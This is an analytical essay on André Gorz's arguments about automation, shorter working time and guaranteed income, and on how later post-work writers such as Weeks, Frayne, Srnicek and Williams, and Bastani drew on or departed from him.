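# André Gorz's influence on post-work thought and on debates about AI and automation

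## What Gorz argued about automation, work and income, 1964–1997

André Gorz (1923–2007) was an Austrian-French philosopher and journalist who wrote about work, technology and ecology from the political left. From 1980 he argued that automation was ending the society in which nearly everyone lives from a full-time job. He thought politics should be used to share out the remaining work, give people more free time and guarantee their income. These ideas later influenced post-work thought, the view that paid work should stop being the centre of income, identity and social life.

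Gorz grew up in Vienna as Gerhard Hirsch and moved to France in the late 1940s, according to Jacobin's *André Gorz's Non-Reformist Reforms Show How We Can Transform the World Today* (2021). He helped to produce *Les Temps Modernes*, the review of Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir, and for almost twenty years he reported on economics for *Le Nouvel Observateur* under the name Michel Bosquet. *André Gorz* (Fourel and Gollain, 2014) traces all his work to the problem of alienation, in which people often cannot recognise themselves in the results of what they do. His remedy changed more than once, so it matters which period of his work a later writer draws on.

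### Non-reformist reform

Gorz's earliest lasting idea, the non-reformist reform, comes from *Strategy for Labor*, which appeared in French in 1964 and, according to Democracy Uprising's *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (2021), in English in 1967. Social democrats of the time hoped to improve capitalism law by law, while revolutionaries feared that every improvement would reconcile workers to the system. Gorz thought a movement could avoid this dilemma by winning reforms within capitalism that shift power and open the way to further change. Such reforms start from what people need, whereas ordinary reforms are limited by the needs of the existing economy. For instance, a pay rise can leave every decision with management, but a right to set the pace of the assembly line gives workers a say that continues after the dispute ends.

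It is hard to tell in advance which kind of reform a proposal is. Gorz himself classed an unconditional basic income as a conservative measure for more than a decade before he supported it.

In the 1960s Gorz still looked for liberation within work. Fourel and Gollain quote his 1967 prediction that production would remain people's primary activity and main tie to society. For Gorz, the struggle was therefore over skill and control on the shop floor. He gave up this position in 1980.

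### Automation and the end of full employment

In *Farewell to the Working Class* (1982; French original 1980), Gorz argued that new technology had broken the power of skilled industrial workers, who could no longer carry the socialist project forward. He set out the economic argument behind this in *Revenu et emploi* (1987), an article for the magazine *Alternatives économiques*. By his figures, West Germany's market output grew by a factor of 3.02 between 1955 and 1985 while total hours worked fell by 27 per cent, so output per hour must have risen about fourfold. Gorz expected total hours to fall by another 30 to 40 per cent within fifteen to twenty years.

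*Farewell* rejects the usual reply that growth would create new jobs to replace the old ones, calling it "absolutely impossible" to restore full employment that way. Gorz explained why in *Critique of Economic Reason*, published in French in 1988. He was answering the French economist and politician Lionel Stoléru, who expected the savings from robots to pay for jobs elsewhere, if only in leisure. Gorz replied that new industries follow the same logic as old ones. He argued that fast-food chains and household machines find buyers because they need less labour than the housework they replace, so moving more of life into the economy saves still more time.

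The weakest part of Gorz's argument is the claim that jobs must keep shrinking. Total hours fall only while output per hour grows faster than output, and the West German figures don't guarantee that it always will. Fourel and Gollain report that several critics used employment statistics to contest the claim and accused Gorz of generalising too far. In *Crisis and Utopia*, Granter and Aroles (2023) discuss Gorz alongside a more recent argument by Jason Smith that workers displaced by machines crowd into services and push wages down there until automating those services is no longer profitable. In Smith's account, the result is a great deal of bad work rather than the disappearance of work. This counts against Gorz's forecast more than his politics, since he too saw a low-paid service sector growing around the automated one.

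Gorz argued that the same saving of labour could produce mass unemployment or a society with far more free time, and he called the choice between them the central political issue of the coming decades. *Paths to Paradise*, the 1983 sequel to *Farewell*, describes the bad outcomes. People shut out of the secure economy might compete desperately to sell domestic or sexual services to the well paid. Or the state might pay them to consume, which would sustain markets and public order. In an extract reproduced in For Work / Against Work's *Gorz Citations*, Gorz argued that the full-time norm persists despite these dangers because it preserves a system of domination based on the work ethic. The norm keeps an elite of permanent staff attached to their jobs and status, and leaves everyone else with casual work or none.

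Gorz coined the phrase "non-class of non-workers" for those outside the elite. Most of them do work, in temporary jobs such as sorting mail in the summer, picking grapes in the autumn and serving in a department store at Christmas. They are a non-class because no trade gives them an identity, and so, unlike the proletariat of Marxist theory, they have no position in production that they might want to take over. Gorz hoped that this detachment would make them a force for change, with the aim of "winning the power no longer to function as a worker". In 1980 he counted the majority of the population among them, but Granter and Aroles observe that he had lowered the share to about half by the end of the decade. His description has proved more accurate than his political hope. Granter and Aroles point out that when coffee-shop staff and delivery riders have organised in recent years, they have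 mostly demanded secure and dignified jobs.

### Heteronomous work and autonomous activity

*Farewell* opens with a deliberately narrow definition of work as something one does for someone else, for a wage, on a schedule and for a purpose that the payer sets. By this definition, a market gardener who grows leeks is working, but a miner who grows them behind his house is not.

Gorz drew on this contrast and on the social critic Ivan Illich to develop the pair of terms for which he is best known, heteronomous work and autonomous activity. Heteronomous work has goals and methods set by a system outside the worker's control, such as a factory or a bureaucracy. Fourel and Gollain quote his description of it as "functions coordinated from the outside by a predetermined organisation". Autonomous activity is what people choose and direct themselves, for its own sake or for one another.

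Until 1980 Gorz passionately advocated workers' self-management, the idea that producers could run the whole of production themselves. He abandoned it because complex production requires more specialised knowledge than any one group of workers can hold, and its parts must fit together across many workplaces. A team that makes ball bearings can choose its own foreman and shifts, but not the diameter of the bearing, which depends on machines being built elsewhere. Railways, telephone networks, courts and currencies likewise need rules that the staff on duty cannot rewrite. Electing the managers would not change this. He therefore thought the sensible course was to make such heteronomous work efficient and as humane as possible, divide both its pleasant parts and its drudgery fairly, and keep it short.

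Gorz called the result a dual society, in which every person spends some time in each sphere. This differs from the splitting of society in two, which he criticised. He also saw some good in the heteronomous sphere. An employer pays for skills that many people have, and can claim nothing beyond the contracted hours. That impersonality frees people from dependence on family and neighbours, and *Paths to Paradise* predicts that many would keep seeking jobs, even dull ones, to escape the narrowness of home or village.

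### The servant economy

In *Critique of Economic Reason* (1989), Gorz argued that if society does not share out the time that automation saves, some people will have well-paid work and too little leisure, while others will have plenty of time and no money. The first group, he argued, would then hire the second to do its chores. His objection to this servant economy is based on simple accounting.

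Suppose that a consultant earns 40 euros an hour and pays a cleaner 10 euros to do an hour of cleaning that the consultant could have done just as fast. The consultant works fifteen minutes to pay the bill and gains forty-five minutes of free time, entirely because of the gap in pay. Society has saved no labour, since the cleaning still takes somebody an hour. If both earned 20 euros an hour, the consultant would have to work a full hour to pay for an hour of cleaning, and would have no reason to hire anyone.

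Gorz did not object to services that free time across the whole of society, so fewer services fail the test than it may seem. If a laundry uses ten minutes of paid labour to do washing that would take the customer an hour, the customer gives up ten minutes' wages and saves fifty minutes overall, even if everyone earns the same, leaving aside the cost of the machines. A nursery in which one adult looks after five children also passes the test, unlike a private nanny for one child.

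Gorz anticipated the economist's objection that the consultant's extra hour produces something more valuable than cleaning, so both sides gain from the exchange. He wrote that this argument assumes that people who do odd jobs could do nothing more skilled, and that those they serve are creative and irreplaceable every minute of the day. In his view, the elite shut out the young people who delivered its croissants and pizzas by refusing to share its work. The strength of his reply depends on how widely a society can spread skilled work, which he asserted more than he demonstrated.

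Domestic servants had made up 14 per cent of Britain's working population between 1851 and 1911. The modern version was harder to see because agencies and service companies now employed most of the servants. Gorz thought the relation between servants and the people they served was the same, and some personal service workers also depended personally on the people they served.

### An income earned over a lifetime

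Shorter hours normally mean lower pay, so sharing out work required a new way of distributing income. From *Paths to Paradise* onwards, Gorz proposed an income for life that would require people to work but whose level would not depend on their hours. "Income should not become independent of work itself, but of working time," he wrote in *The Right to an Income and the Right to Work*, a section of the *Critique*.

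Each person would owe society a fixed quantity of work. Fourel and Gollain put it at up to 20,000 hours over a lifetime, the figure that Gorz kept until the mid-1990s. The *Critique* and the 1987 article give a range of 20,000 to 30,000 hours, which the article credits to the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson. Gorz took 1,600 hours as the full-time year of the 1980s, so the range equals twelve and a half to just under nineteen years of full-time work, less than half of a forty-year working life. Spread evenly over those forty years, it comes to between a little under ten and about fourteen and a half hours a week.

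Gorz wanted to lower the full-time year in stages, to 1,400, then 1,200, then 1,000 hours over fifteen to twenty years. The final target matches his forecast, since cutting 1,600 hours by 30 to 40 per cent leaves between 960 and 1,120. People could work two days a week or every other month, or take a year or two off to study, build a house or nurse a dying friend, while still receiving their normal income.

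Employers would pay only for the hours worked, and a social fund would make up the rest with what Guy Aznar, another advocate of shorter hours, called the second cheque. The money would come from indirect taxes, above all on goods that automation was making cheaper. The article in Alternatives économiques admits that shorter hours could not come with full compensation in pay until the existing unemployment had largely gone. To deal with people who refused to work, a computer would keep an account of everyone's hours. Anyone who fell too far behind would get a warning letter or two before the second cheque stopped.

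In the first part of *The Right to an Income and The Right to Work*, Gorz defended the duty to work on the grounds that rights and duties imply each other. He argued that a society that asks nothing of a person denies that person full membership and can withdraw what it grants as a favour. He also drew on history. Under the Speenhamland system of 1795, English parishes topped up the incomes of the rural poor, and landowners responded by replacing permanent farmhands with day labourers whom the parish fed out of season. Gorz thought a modern guaranteed minimum income might subsidise casual jobs in the same way, and might also serve as a wage for housework that kept women at home. He concluded that the guaranteed minimum was a right-wing idea unless it was explicitly a step towards sharing out work.

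### Why the income became unconditional

In *Reclaiming Work*, published in French in 1997, Gorz stopped arguing for a duty to work. Conversations with supporters of universal basic income, a regular payment to every person with no means test or duty to work, helped change his mind, as did the philosopher Jean-Marie Vincent, who persuaded him to reread a few pages of Marx.

Those pages, now known as the Fragment on Machines, belong to the *Grundrisse*, notebooks that Marx filled in 1857–58. Marx argues that as industry develops, wealth comes to depend less on the hours people work and more on the state of science and its use in production. Knowledge that society holds in common, the "general intellect", becomes a productive force in its own right. Marx sees a contradiction in capitalism, which drives labour time towards a minimum yet still treats it as the measure and source of wealth. In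 a society that had overcome this contradiction, free time would be the measure of wealth. Gorz had already drawn on the *Grundrisse* in *Paths to Paradise* to support his case about automation. In the 1990s he read it for what it implied about knowledge, a subject he returned to in *The Immaterial* (2003). Many others on the left were reading the same pages, so a later author who cites them may not have been influenced by Gorz.

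In a 1998 interview, republished as *Miseria del presente, ricchezza del possibile* (2017), Gorz said that four reasons had convinced him that a basic income should be unconditional, and he explained two. First, the hours people spend in direct production had become trivial compared with the time they spend acquiring the abilities it requires, so it made no sense to base the right to an income on hours of production. Basing it on learning time would be no better, because some authority would have to decide which kinds of self-development were useful enough to earn money. Second, he objected to a proposal by Jeremy Rifkin, the American author of *The End of Work* (1995), to reserve a basic income for people who did unpaid community service. Gorz said that people who need to volunteer in order to eat are no longer volunteering, because the condition turns the income into a wage and the service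 into a kind of job.

Fourel and Gollain add that once performance depends on imagination and the ability to cooperate, it becomes hard to define a standard quantity of work that everyone owes, such as the 20,000 hours.

These arguments fit a software designer much better than a cleaner, whose hours are as easy to count as ever. Another argument, from *Reclaiming Work*, is more relevant to the people in Gorz's servant economy. Gorz argues that an income too small to live on pushes people into any job on offer and so subsidises bad employers, while a sufficient income lets them turn jobs down. This answers the worry about Speenhamland if the payment is high enough, but it doesn't address his own objection from the 1980s that such schemes risked a taxpayers' revolt.

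He also rejected an argument his interviewers offered, that people deserve pay for their activities outside work because those activities make them more productive. He replied that this would turn the whole of life into work, when the point of free time is that nobody has to account for it.

Gorz never meant the guaranteed income to stand alone. *Labour and the death of work*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, lists the other parts of his programme as a redistribution of work and new forms of cooperation and exchange. In the interview, Gorz asked for a right to choose one's working hours and for well-equipped places where people could learn and produce things together outside the market. He warned that without such changes, a guaranteed income would be the wage of exclusion, with which the powerful buy the right to enjoy their wealth in peace.

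## Weeks and Frayne: Gorz in the critique of the work ethic, 2011–2015

Two books against the work ethic, the belief that paid work is a moral duty and the proper centre of a life, drew on Gorz to very different degrees. Kathi Weeks, a feminist political theorist at Duke University, quotes him to support an argument she builds largely from other sources. David Frayne, a lecturer in social sciences at Cardiff University when his book came out, takes his basic definitions from Gorz.

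### Weeks and the demand for less work

The quotation comes near the end of the first chapter of Weeks's *The Problem with Work* (2011), on the history and present uses of the work ethic. It is from Gorz's *Reclaiming Work, Beyond the Wage-Based Society* (1999), the English edition of his 1997 book. Gorz observes there that people praised work most obsessively as the source of social ties and personal identity once it could no longer provide them. He adds that insecure, intermittent jobs no longer perform any of the five functions that the psychologist Marie Jahoda identified when she studied the unemployed of Marienthal, Austria, in the early 1930s: a timetable, contact with other people, a shared purpose, status and regular activity.

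This fits Weeks's view that the work ethic matters more to employers now than it did in the industrial period. In *The Problems with Work*, a New Labor Forum article about the book, she explains that service firms cannot script or watch every encounter with a customer, so they profit from staff who bring the right attitude. The article does not mention Gorz.

Weeks supports campaigns for more jobs and for better ones, but thinks neither is enough. She doubts that full employment is achievable, because policymakers treat it as bad for the economy. She also warns that employers can turn demands for better work to their own advantage, for example by making multi-skilling into multitasking and a say in decisions into an extra responsibility. This warning applies to the control over the shop floor that Gorz championed in the 1960s.

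She therefore adds two demands for less work. The first is a thirty-hour week with no loss of pay. Over 47 working weeks, this comes to 1,410 hours a year, roughly the first of the three stages by which Gorz had hoped to reach 1,000 hours. Gorz had planned a social fund to make up the lost pay, whereas Weeks's article leaves open who would cover it.

Her second demand is a guaranteed basic income. It would help people who are out of work and strengthen everyone else's bargaining position. Weeks also points out that the family, the other main way people receive income, serves many of them badly. A basic income would make it easier to choose whom to live with.

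Weeks hopes that campaigning for these reforms will lead people to ask why some productive contributions earn an income and others do not. Gorz's non-reformist reforms were also meant to open the way to further change, but Weeks does not use his term in the article, so her idea is similar to his rather than borrowed from him.

Weeks and Gorz differ more over automation, which her book does not discuss in depth. She told her Spanish translator, Álvaro Briales (2021), in *La pregunta no es cómo producir igual o más riqueza social*, that support for a basic income should not depend on whether machines destroy jobs. She said that unequal wages, dangerous workplaces and unpaid care were more urgent reasons, and that a focus on technology distracts people from asking who makes investment decisions. From 1980 onwards, Gorz based his case on the labour that machines save, so refuting his employment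 forecast weakens his argument but not hers.

### The dispute over housework

Weeks develops her case for basic income from the 1970s campaign for wages for housework. Its supporters argued that the wage economy depends on people, mostly women, who feed, clothe and raise its workers without pay, and they demanded wages for this labour. Weeks accepts their analysis but proposes a basic income instead. Because everyone would receive it, it would support unpaid care without making anyone a salaried housewife.

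Gorz opposed paying for housework, partly because he feared that a wage would keep women at home. Another reason follows from how he classified activities. In the *Critique*, he places servants' work among commodity activities and "work-for-oneself" outside them. Green European Journal gives the example of cooking, which on Gorz's view becomes work in the modern sense only when it enters the commercial sphere. A wage for cooking the family's dinner would thus make it a different kind of activity.

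An unconditional income largely avoids both objections, because nobody has to stay at home to receive it or count the hours they spend cooking. By 1997 Gorz had arrived at a policy close to the one Weeks would later defend, but their reasons conflict. Weeks complains that employers profit from the time people spend developing their knowledge, emotional skills and social networks without paying for it. She told Briales that society needs a more reliable way of rewarding all forms of work. Gorz had rejected this kind of argument in his 1998 interview because he thought it turned the whole of life into work. His position is politically safer in one respect, because if a basic income rewards people for contributing, its opponents can reasonably ask each recipient what they contributed.

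Weeks pays more attention to what happens inside the home. She objects to using the slogan "more time for the family" to argue for shorter hours, because it leaves out people without families and hides domestic violence and unpaid labour. Gorz hoped that free time would let people do more for themselves and one another, from repairs to informal education. But women already do most of the unpaid work, and unless that changes, some of their new free time could become a second shift. Helen Hester and Nick Srnicek later took up the problem in *After Work*. According to Boston Review, they argue that post-work politics must address such labour.

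### Frayne's definitions and interviews

In *The Refusal of Work*, Frayne (2015) explicitly follows Gorz's observation that modern societies understand work as activity carried out for a wage, and repeats his example of the market gardener and the miner growing leeks. From the *Critique* he takes the category of "work-for-ourselves", which people do for their own benefit or for others with whom they have a relationship outside the market. Such work has the quality of a gift, though a sense of obligation may lie behind it. Frayne contrasts both waged work and work-for-ourselves with autonomous activities, and repeats Gorz's sign of an autonomous activity, that carrying it out may be as satisfying as achieving its goal.

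These distinctions allow Frayne to criticise employment without recommending idleness. Someone who leaves a job to care for a parent has stopped working in the first sense, but may be busier than before. The distinctions also show why he thinks shorter hours matter. In a society organised around jobs, work-for-ourselves shrinks to shopping, cooking and cleaning, which people squeeze into evenings and weekends.

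Frayne also takes up Gorz's "politics of time", which concerns how a society should use the hours that rising productivity saves. CounterPunch's *An Agenda for a Politics of Time* quotes Frayne as saying that Gorz represents a "forgotten struggle of the Left" for workers' right to rich and interesting lives outside work. Frayne endorses a basic income, as Gorz did from 1997. The reviewer adds that Frayne does not seem to expect the working class to lead the campaign for it, a view Gorz had also reached in *Farewell*.

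In the second half of the book, Frayne reports interviews with people in Britain who had cut their working hours to a minimum or given up paid work altogether. He explored why they had done so, how they coped in a society that expects people to have jobs, and how they used their time. According to CounterPunch, they said their lives had improved. Some wrote and others made music. But in *The Refusal of Work* (2016), Cardiff University's announcement of the book, Frayne said he was not implying that the people he met had discovered a key to happiness.

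The interviews support one modest claim of Gorz's, that people can fill their time with activities they direct themselves even when the society around them disapproves. They cannot show how many people would do so. Frayne's interviewees had chosen to resist work, and a study of such people will tend to miss those who tried it and went back to full-time jobs. Gabriel (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, surveyed research on unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses, and identified three key factors in their wellbeing without work: the society they live in, including its norms and safety net; whether they can find the benefits of work elsewhere, for example in volunteering or hobbies; and whether they left work voluntarily. We can therefore learn little from Frayne's interviews about workers displaced by machines, the people Gorz was most worried about.

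### Who does the necessary work?

Frayne's interviewees could leave their jobs because other people kept growing food and driving buses. Alex Gourevitch, a political theorist at Brown University, focuses on this dependence in "Post-Work Socialism" (2022), an essay in Catalyst. He names Gorz and Weeks among the thinkers who treat work as purely a burden and would let each person decide whether to work.

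Gourevitch begins by imagining a society of one billion people that produces enough food, housing and medical care for only 800 million. If everyone receives a basic income, prices rise until it no longer covers basic needs, and some people have to take jobs to make up the difference. The income is unconditional for each person but, in his phrase, "collectively conditional" on enough people doing the right work.

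Gourevitch then asks why people would do their share of the work. Societies get people to work by force, including the threat of poverty, by a culture that values work, or by incentives. A full basic income removes the threat of poverty, and post-work writers also want to weaken the culture. That leaves incentives, and Gourevitch thinks only extremely high wages would attract enough people who felt no obligation to do their share, though he offers no estimate. Survey answers give his worry some support. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) found that most workers said they would leave their present job if they could keep their salary as a guaranteed income, but a basic income would replace only part of most salaries.

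Gourevitch also expects a free society to need its workers to produce more than food and shelter. People who want to do science, redesign a city or stage a concert need laboratories, materials and instruments, which a basic income is too small to buy. He concludes that time without a job is fully free only if people also have the means to do something with it, and others have to produce those means.

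The objection is strongest against a basic income that covers every need in a society that attaches no value to working. Weeks's proposals are more cautious. In a passage of her book reproduced in For Work / Against Work's *Theme: Kathi Weeks*, she says that questioning the work ethic does not mean denying "the necessity of productive activity". Her thirty-hour week presupposes that most people still have jobs, and in New Labor Forum she describes a basic income that would ease the economic pressure to work "somewhat". Gourevitch's essay does not refute her case for that kind of basic income, because he sets aside arguments for a basic income as a reform within capitalism. But he is right that her longer-term vision needs an account of how the necessary work would get done.

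Gorz had given such an account in the 1980s, when he proposed that everyone owe a fixed quantity of work over a lifetime. In a passage of the *Critique* that CounterPunch quotes, he argues that the savings in working time "are the work of society as a whole" and must be shared out justly through politics. This is close to Gourevitch's alternative, in which everyone does a fair share and the eight-hour day might become a four-hour day. Gourevitch's description of Gorz is therefore misleading for most of the 1980s and 1990s.

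Gorz and Gourevitch still disagree about what sharing would achieve. Gourevitch believes that necessary labour can become an expression of freedom if people control the economy democratically and accept their share as a duty. Gorz doubted that democratic control could make heteronomous work an expression of freedom, and wanted to keep such work short. His scheme also relied on a financial penalty for refusing to work, which Gourevitch would count as a form of force. Gourevitch relies instead on a socialist work ethic, and says little about what would happen if too few people adopted it.

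Gorz's change of mind in 1997 removed much of his answer. He still wanted to redistribute work and let people choose their hours, but he could no longer require anyone to do a share. His reasons for dropping the duty are weakest for jobs whose hours are still easy to count, such as cleaning, farm work and transport, which are among the jobs that concern Gourevitch. Gorz could reply that many people would still want jobs to get away from home or village, as he had predicted in *Paths to Paradise*. But they might not want the jobs that most needed doing, and without the duty he would have to depend on better pay and conditions to fill them. The left is still discussing the problem. *How Will We Get People to Work Under Socialism?* (2026), a Jacobin interview with Nick French, is about this problem and warns against far-fetched assumptions about the liberating effects of technology.

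### The need to contribute

Jan Kandiyali, a philosopher at Durham University, objects to post-work thought even if the necessary work would still get done. In *Marx on work and the good life*, he told Hugo de Camps (2026) that Marx saw work in which people develop their abilities while meeting the needs of others as a vital part of a good life. *Marx Believed Meaningful Work Was Central to the Good Life* (2026), the interview's first publication, in Jacobin, sums up the point as a need for recognition of one's contribution to society.

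Kandiyali explains his view by criticising an image from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. In Cohen's jazz band, each musician plays for their own self-realisation and needs the others only to supply the rest of the music. Kandiyali thinks this leaves out that the players could also care about one another and find value in helping one another flourish.

Much of the apparent conflict with Gorz comes from the word "work". Kandiyali counts charity work and excludes paid jobs such as making gambling technology more addictive, so he does not mean wage labour. Gorz and Frayne would call most unpaid help to others "work-for-ourselves" or "autonomous activity", and they want people to have more time for it. Frayne's musicians and writers could meet Kandiyali's standard if they have an audience, because he includes cultural goods and entertainment among human needs.

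Kandiyali's criticism identifies a weak point in Frayne's categories. Work-for-ourselves benefits people one already knows, and autonomous activities need not benefit anyone else. In Frayne's account, paid work is the kind that serves society in general. A person who lost all access to jobs might therefore have plenty to do but no way of being useful to strangers. *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’* reaches a similar conclusion. It assumes widespread technological unemployment and argues that people could find all the benefits of work elsewhere except social contribution.

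In the 1980s Gorz largely agreed, since he saw the duty to work as part of full membership of society. Kandiyali (2022), in *Sharing Burdensome Work*, proposes something similar for necessary but unpleasant tasks. He argues that sharing them would make people appreciate one another's labour more and reduce inequalities of status.

Dropping the duty to work is less of a problem for Gorz against Kandiyali than against Gourevitch, because Kandiyali says that a good society gives people a real opportunity to flourish without forcing them to take it. Gorz's later programme could provide such opportunities by giving people the right to choose their working hours and by providing well-equipped places where they can produce things together. These places would have to be open to everyone, and what people made there would have to be useful to others, which an income alone cannot ensure.

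## Srnicek and Williams, Mason and Bastani: Gorz and the demand for full automation, 2015–2020

Weeks argued for less work without relying on any forecast about machines. Three later books made machines central to the argument again, as Gorz had in 1980. Srnicek and Williams (2015) called for a fully automated economy in *Inventing the Future*. Paul Mason, a British economics journalist, published *Postcapitalism* the same year. Aaron Bastani, a co-founder of the left-wing British outlet Novara Media, published *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* in 2019.

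A joint review of Srnicek and Williams's book and Mason's in the London Review of Books credits them with reviving technological optimism, programmes and demands, which seemed to have disappeared from left-wing thought in the late 1960s. Gorz is an exception, since he spent much of the 1980s drawing up a programme for an automated economy.

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams are the best-known advocates of left accelerationism, the view that the left should speed up technologies such as automation and use them for ends beyond capitalism. They set out this view in a 2013 manifesto. In the book they contrast it with "folk politics", their name for the left's preference for local, immediate and short-lived action, such as protest camps. They think such action can win small victories but cannot change an economy.

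### The four demands

Srnicek and Williams make four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income and a weaker work ethic. They want machines to produce as much as possible because they think that, without full automation, a society must either organise life around work to produce plenty, as the Soviet Union did, or free people from work and leave them poor. To speed up automation, they propose public investment, higher minimum wages and research into machines that replace workers instead of assisting them.

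Srnicek and Williams cite estimates that machines could take over between 47 and 80 per cent of existing jobs, and treat this range as "the outer limit of a political project against work" rather than a prediction. "Full" automation is therefore a goal to move towards, and they expect people to go on doing some jobs because machines do them badly, because machines cost more than workers, or because many people believe that humans ought to do them, as with raising children.

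Srnicek and Williams prefer to shorten the working week through a three-day weekend with no cut in pay. To economists who point out that past automation did not cause mass unemployment, they reply that the working week also shrank during the main periods of automation, so the remaining work was shared among more people. Gorz had likewise argued that saved labour could produce either unemployment or free time, depending on politics.

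Srnicek and Williams argue that a basic income must be enough to live on, go to everyone unconditionally and supplement the welfare state. A payment set too low would subsidise employers, and one that replaced public services would turn those services into markets. From 1997, Gorz had also called for a sufficient and unconditional income.

Srnicek and Williams intend their demands to reinforce one another. If a warehouse machine costs 15 euros for every hour of labour it saves, an employer who can find staff at 12 euros an hour will not buy it. But if a basic income lets people refuse such jobs and the wage rises to 18 euros, the machine saves the employer 3 euros an hour. A basic income would thus speed up automation, and Srnicek and Williams cite Gorz for this point.

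### What Srnicek and Williams took from Gorz

*Inventing the Future* does not list Gorz in its index or name him in the main text of the chapter that presents the four demands. That chapter's notes cite *Paths to Paradise* four times, and a note to the conclusion cites it once more. Besides the link between wages and machines, Srnicek and Williams cite him on three points in the chapter on the demands: that unions cannot win shorter hours on their own, because some sectors can automate far more than others; that governments could fund a basic income; and that everyone's activity deserves payment, because everyone helps keep the economy going.

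The claim about payment fits badly with Gorz's later refusal to treat a basic income as pay for what people do outside work. Srnicek and Williams come closer to him when they add that income should depend on need and that a basic income values people "simply for being people". But *Paths to Paradise* still tied the income to a duty to work, so it cannot be their source for an unconditional income. They credit Weeks much more, saying the chapter owes much to her "both explicitly and implicitly".

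The most visible trace of Gorz in Srnicek and Williams is the phrase "non-reformist reforms", which they use for their demands without naming him. They give such demands three features. The demands push at the limits of what capitalism can concede. They build on existing tendencies, which makes them more practicable than dreams of revolution. Most importantly, they shift the balance of political forces and provide a platform for further change. The notes to this passage cite Weeks and an essay by Ben Trott.

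That most important feature is close to Gorz's own definition, but it involves a different kind of power. In the 1960s, Gorz wanted workers to gain power on the shop floor. Srnicek and Williams want a "post-work consensus" across society to replace the market-centred one of recent decades, and they expect the change to take decades more.

A basic income and shorter hours pass Gorz's test for a non-reformist reform, because workers who can turn down a job can bargain harder. Full automation on its own may fail it, since a firm that replaces its warehouse staff with robots has fewer people who can strike. Srnicek and Williams expect automation under present conditions to increase unemployment and enrich the owners of the machines, although they add that a few technicians could still bring an automated system to a halt. Full automation is therefore non-reformist only if the other demands come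 with it.

### Mason's network and Bastani's Marx

In *The Free Machine*, a review of Mason's *Postcapitalism*, Lucas lists Gorz among the thinkers whose insights Mason combined, alongside Marx, the revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg and the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. The list does not show which of Gorz's ideas Mason accepted.

Mason and Gorz are closest on the question of who will bring about change. According to an article published by the P2P Foundation, Mason gives this role to "the network" and no longer to the industrial working class. Gorz had given up on the same class in *Farewell* and placed his hopes in people without stable jobs, but he never explained convincingly how they would come to act together. Mason's answer has an advantage here because a network already connects its members. However, being connected does not give them a common interest. For example, a software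 engineer and a delivery rider may use the same app every day and want opposite things from it.

Bastani (2020), in *Marx was a Fully Automated Luxury Communist*, an extract from his book, writes instead that fully automated luxury communism began with Marx. *The Palace of the Future Is Nearly Complete*, a review in Commune, objects that he relies on Marx's most technologically determinist passages, including the Fragment on Machines.

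Gorz and Bastani both drew on the same notebooks by Marx, which is enough to explain why both expected machinery to undermine an economy based on hours of work. Srnicek and Williams cite Bastani's early calls for "fully automated luxury communism" as part of a discussion they hoped to join, but that is not evidence that he drew on Gorz.

### Can machines make life free?

Two years before Bastani's book, his own outlet published a defence of Gorz against this way of thinking. In *6 Things André Gorz Can Teach Us About Building a Post-Work Society*, Vrasti (2017) contrasts Gorz's society of free time with what she calls Srnicek and Williams's "machine-powered leisure dreams". On her reading, machines belong to the heteronomous sphere, where the system sets the goals and methods. They can make work lighter and help a society produce and distribute what it needs, but they cannot by themselves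 make life free or more democratic.

A driverless railway, for example, saves society the hours that drivers used to work. Everyone who uses or maintains the line must still follow the timetable, the signalling and the safety rules, and few people understand the software well enough to change it. Automation has reduced heteronomous work without turning what is left into autonomous activity. Whether life becomes freer depends on what the former drivers can do with their time.

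Srnicek and Williams disagree with Gorz on this point. In their conclusion they write that people will do the remaining labour out of their own desires, not because employers or the need to survive force them to. Gorz could accept that a sufficient income removes the threat of poverty, but a volunteer in the signal box would still have to follow the same rules as an employee.

Vrasti finds another difference in how they would distribute skilled work. Gorz wanted everyone to have some of it, through shorter hours, job rotation and lifelong learning. She argues that doing skilled work in public, for strangers, helps people look beyond their own concerns and feel connected to society. Srnicek and Williams rely more on wages. They expect people with a basic income to refuse boring or dangerous jobs until employers pay more for them, while attractive jobs come to pay less. Higher pay might well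 attract enough street sweepers, but it would not train them for other work.

Vrasti also defends the small-scale activity that Srnicek and Williams distrust. Gorz wanted people to spend the time they saved on mutual aid, friendship and care in their neighbourhoods, and she thinks he saw technical progress and local life as parts of the same project. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, because Gorz did not expect neighbourhood groups to replace national policies on hours and income, and Srnicek and Williams hope people will use their free time to build communities.

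Her essay overstates the contrast in two places. She criticises post-work programmes that hope to eliminate work entirely, but Srnicek and Williams expect some work to remain and deny that a post-work society would be "simply a realm of play". She also writes that Gorz did not spend much time thinking about automation. This fairly describes the parts of the *Critique* she relies on, but *Farewell* and *Paths to Paradise* start from the labour that machines save. Granter and Aroles more accurately describe technology in Gorz's thought as making liberation easier without being its only cause. Srnicek and Williams likewise deny that technology leads automatically to a post-work society.

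### Abundance or enough

The ecological disagreement is mainly with Bastani. Dale (2019), in *Climate, communism and the Age of Affluence?*, writes that climate breakdown is Bastani's overriding concern. Bastani warns that warming above 2°C could set off a chain of further effects, and he proposes accelerating technological progress in response. A review, *Aaron Bastani, ‘Fully Automated Luxury Communism’*, describes the society he expects as a communism based on "extreme supply".

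Gorz wanted self-limitation, in which people decide together how much is enough and produce no more than that. He saw free time as one of the things they could choose instead of more goods. Granter and Aroles credit him with coining the term "degrowth" in 1972.

The two approaches lead to different results even if the technology works. If each product takes half as much energy to make but people consume three times as many products, total energy use rises by half. Bastani could answer that this does not matter once the energy is clean. That is reasonable for carbon emissions, but more products still need more metals, land and water. Gorz's approach has a political weakness, because people who have never had enough may not welcome a campaign for restraint.

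Srnicek and Williams fall between the two. They reject what they call the austere life promised by anti-modernists, and describe clean energy as virtually limitless. But they also defend the shorter week as a climate policy, arguing that rising productivity should give people less work rather than more output. This argument is close to self-limitation, though they do not use the term.

Gorz was not consistently suspicious of technology either. In *André Gorz, de l’existentialisme au salut par les TIC*, Flipo describes how Gorz came to place hope in information and communication technologies after 1983, and asks whether this was a return to a more classical Marxism. Flipo thinks Gorz overlooked how far ecology calls modern society itself into question. Gorz's earlier ecological writing therefore contrasts more sharply with Bastani's than the work of his last two decades does.

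### Why automation may be slow

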